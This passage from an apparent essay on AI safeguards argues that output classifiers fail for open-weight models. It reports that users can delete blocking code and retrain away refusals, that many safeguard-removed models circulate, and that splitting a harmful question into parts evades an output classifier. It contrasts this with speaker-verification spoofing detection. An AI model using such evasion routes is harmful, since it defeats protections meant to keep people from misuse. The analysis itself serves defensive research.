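Publishing the classifier along with the model doesn't solve this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can delete the code that blocks harmful use and retrain the model to undo its refusals. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but they can download a model that someone else has altered. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count doesn't show how capable the models are or how many are variants of the same few originals.

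A company that hosts an open-weight model can still put a classifier on its own service, which may prevent misuse by people who can't run the model themselves. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that neither classifiers nor usage rules provide reliable assurance once the weights are public. Lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves, for example through training that makes harmful abilities harder to restore.

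### Why speaker verification needs no such theorem

Whether a language model's answer is harmful may depend on what the reader already knows, what they intend to do and what they ask next. By contrast, a speaker verification system checks whether the customer spoke the recorded words, which doesn't depend on what the bank later does with the recording.

Every recording is either genuine or forged, but a detector may not be able to tell which. If a forger's recordings had exactly the same statistical properties as the customer's, every log-likelihood ratio would be 0 and no detector could do better than guess. This explanation of failure doesn't depend on undecidable problems or cryptography, and testers can measure how close forgers have come to matching the customer by comparing the scores of genuine and forged speech. The bank can sometimes resolve a doubtful case by calling the customer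 back.

MaryTTS, the ASVspoof 5 synthesiser that joins fragments of real speech, is the closest equivalent in speech to splitting a question into parts. The forger must join the fragments before playing them to the bank, so the countermeasure can check the whole forgery. But someone who splits a question combines the answers after they leave the service, where the output classifier can't check the result.
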